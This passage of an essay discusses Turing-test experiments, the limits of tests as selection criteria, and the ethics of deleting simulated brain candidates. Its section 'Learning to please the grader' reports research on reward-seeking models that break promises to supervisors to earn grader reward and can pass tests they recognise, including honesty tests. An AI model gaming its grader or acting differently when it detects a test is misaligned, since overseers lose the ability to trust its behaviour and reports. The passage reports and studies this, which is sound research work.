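In 2025 language models passed a three-party imitation game. Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online research platform for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine at the same time, and after at most five minutes decided which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

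Some models received minimal instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Machine | Instructions | Games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With character | 56% |
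| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

A later experiment with 15-minute games gave similar results. GPT-5 with the character won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%, so lack of time doesn't explain why interrogators failed. In a smaller Finnish-language study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges finished 17 games with the right answer, 16 with the wrong one and 3 undecided.

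These results show that a machine can pass the test, but also that the game would work poorly as a fitness function. GPT-4.5 doubled its success rate when given a character description, which changed its manner of speaking but added no new abilities. GPT-4o can write computer programs, yet it did no better than ELIZA. A search that used these scores would mostly select for the right manner of speaking. Jones and Bergen had run a small search of this kind beforehand, trying five sets of instructions and seven models and keeping the combinations that did best.

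The interrogators' methods explain much of this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some took ignorance as a sign of being human, and they were often right. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems.

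A success rate of 73% is also odd in a test of whether two things are indistinguishable, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and some would beat most others in such a test.

Rapaport's *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (2025) sets out three claims that can't all be true: anything that passes the test can think, current language models pass, and current language models don't think. After these experiments, the second is hard to deny. Block's followers would reject the first. The third has also become harder to defend since language models began to prove famous conjectures, but that evidence comes from the proofs rather than the imitation game.

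Someone who copies a brain would want a stricter test, in which friends try to tell the copy from the original. Wellyanto and colleagues built a language-model system that used ten years of one researcher's private messages, and had the researcher's friends and colleagues chat with the system and the researcher together. The friends and colleagues picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. That result could easily be chance with so few rounds, so the study can't show how good the imitation was. Like the diary-trained model described earlier, the system would not have been an emulation even if it had fooled everyone.

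### Learning to please the grader

In all the cases so far, somebody could in principle have spotted the false candidate by watching it more carefully. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking models, which look exactly like the genuine candidate during training. A reward-seeking model does whatever it expects the grader, the automatic procedure that scores its answers, to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, this model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions, so both get the same score and selection can't separate them.

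To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been less reliable, because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test.

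The models came from different stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training. An earlier model broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a model from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the grader's influence grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average across 14 programming evaluations, models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

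The researchers also compared an open-weight model with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat. Rewarding one kind of cheating had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

A reward-seeking model can pass any test it recognises, including a test of honesty. This is the general trick that makes repeated testing fail in the calculation above. Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by checking how the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs change. Their method needs no theory of how the model thinks, but it does require a way to change one belief while leaving the rest of the model mostly alone, which nobody knows how to do reliably in a simulated brain.

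### Whether a good test is already a theory

When researchers discovered that a program had exploited their test, they usually rewrote the test. To do so, they had to state a requirement they had taken for granted, for example that a sorted list must contain the original numbers. Lehman and colleagues also describe a search for layouts of underground rock that would explain the echoes from controlled explosions. Some layouts scored very well on a standard formula, but an expert saw at once that they were impossible jumbles. The formula did not include the expert's knowledge of what rock looks like.

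A test of intelligence with no loopholes would have to include a lot of such unstated knowledge. The universal intelligence formula was an attempt to write some of it down. On this view, the brute-force proposal still requires a theory, but the person who designs the test needs it instead of the person who designs the brain.

Stoica's *Turing Test, Easy to Pass; Human Mind, Hard to Understand* describes an extreme case, in which a test is specified exactly enough for a computer to decide which answers to accept. A program can then pass by generating every possible answer, shortest first, and giving the first one the test accepts. A complete test therefore contains everything needed to pass it except the computing time. Finding a 40-character answer this way could take $10^{80}$ trials.

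But Stoica doesn't think such a program would show any understanding of the mind. He compares it to an artillery table that lists the path of a projectile for every starting speed and direction. Newton's laws give the same paths in a few lines. The table and the laws pass the same test, and Stoica suggests that the length of the shortest program anyone has found measures how well people understand the subject.

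That seems the better answer if a theory of intelligence has to be good enough to design from. Smeaton could measure which steam engine did more work per bushel of coal without a theory of heat, and the program that checks a proof in Lean contains no method for finding one. But both tests measure what people want, and a proof that passes is correct however the machine found it. A test of general intelligence or good intentions can only sample what people care about. Choosing a sample that a powerful search can't exploit requires some understanding of what the sample leaves out, and a stronger search requires a test built on more theory.

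### The candidates that fail

The proposal also has a moral problem. Turing imagined an experimenter who teaches one child machine and then tries another, but he did not ask what happens to the first. Someone searching blindly for a one-in-a-million brain would raise about a million candidates for twenty simulated years each, or 20 million years of life in total, and would then delete nearly all of them.

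Failing the imitation game doesn't show that a candidate has no experiences, since a baby or a dog would fail it too. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that an AI that doesn't differ from a human being in any morally relevant way deserves similar moral consideration, and that such AIs are possible. On this argument, being found by a search rather than born to parents would count against a candidate only if someone could explain why that matters morally.

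The most developed rule for such cases concerns animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed that people assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the real one, and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, scientists who would give a real mouse painkillers should give an emulated mouse virtual ones. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg suggested this measure. The rule lets research go ahead before anyone knows whether software can suffer, while taking precautions in case it can.

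It is harder to apply to a brute-force search, because an evolved brain isn't a copy of anything. The searcher could compare it with the animal whose behaviour is most similar, but a candidate might suffer badly and behave unlike any animal. Blocking its pain would also require knowing which of its neurons produce pain, the sort of knowledge the proposal was meant to do without.

Yudkowsky proposed a different safeguard in 2008. He worried that an AI might predict people by making models so detailed that the models were themselves people. He wanted a procedure that would examine each simulation before it ran and allow it only if it was definitely not a person. The procedure could reject any number of harmless simulations as long as it never allowed a person, so its designers would need to know only some features that every person has, not a full theory of consciousness.

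This could work for an AI that has other ways to make its predictions. In a search for human-level brains, it would rule out every candidate worth finding, since each of them might be a person. A filter for persons would also let a simulated mouse through, so the search would still need something like Sandberg's rule.

Another reply is that the searcher doesn't have to delete anyone. A program can pause a simulated brain, save its state and resume it later. Saving a million brains of 800 terabytes each would take about 27 million hard disks of 30 terabytes, which is expensive but possible. Saving them would mostly postpone the question, because somebody would still have to decide whether to run them again. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. He is unsure whether it would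 be acceptable to store them while scientists tried to make a better version. A search would deliberately produce far more of these emulations.

Someone could also answer that simulated brains have no experiences, however intelligent they are. In that case, neither the failed candidates nor the successful one matters morally. People who expect a successful candidate to have a mind like ours can't use this answer, because a candidate that narrowly failed would probably have one too. Guided search needs far fewer candidates than blind search, but it makes the moral problem worse in one respect. As the search improves, more of the candidates it discards are almost the same as those it keeps, and a few points on an unreliable test may decide which continue to exist.
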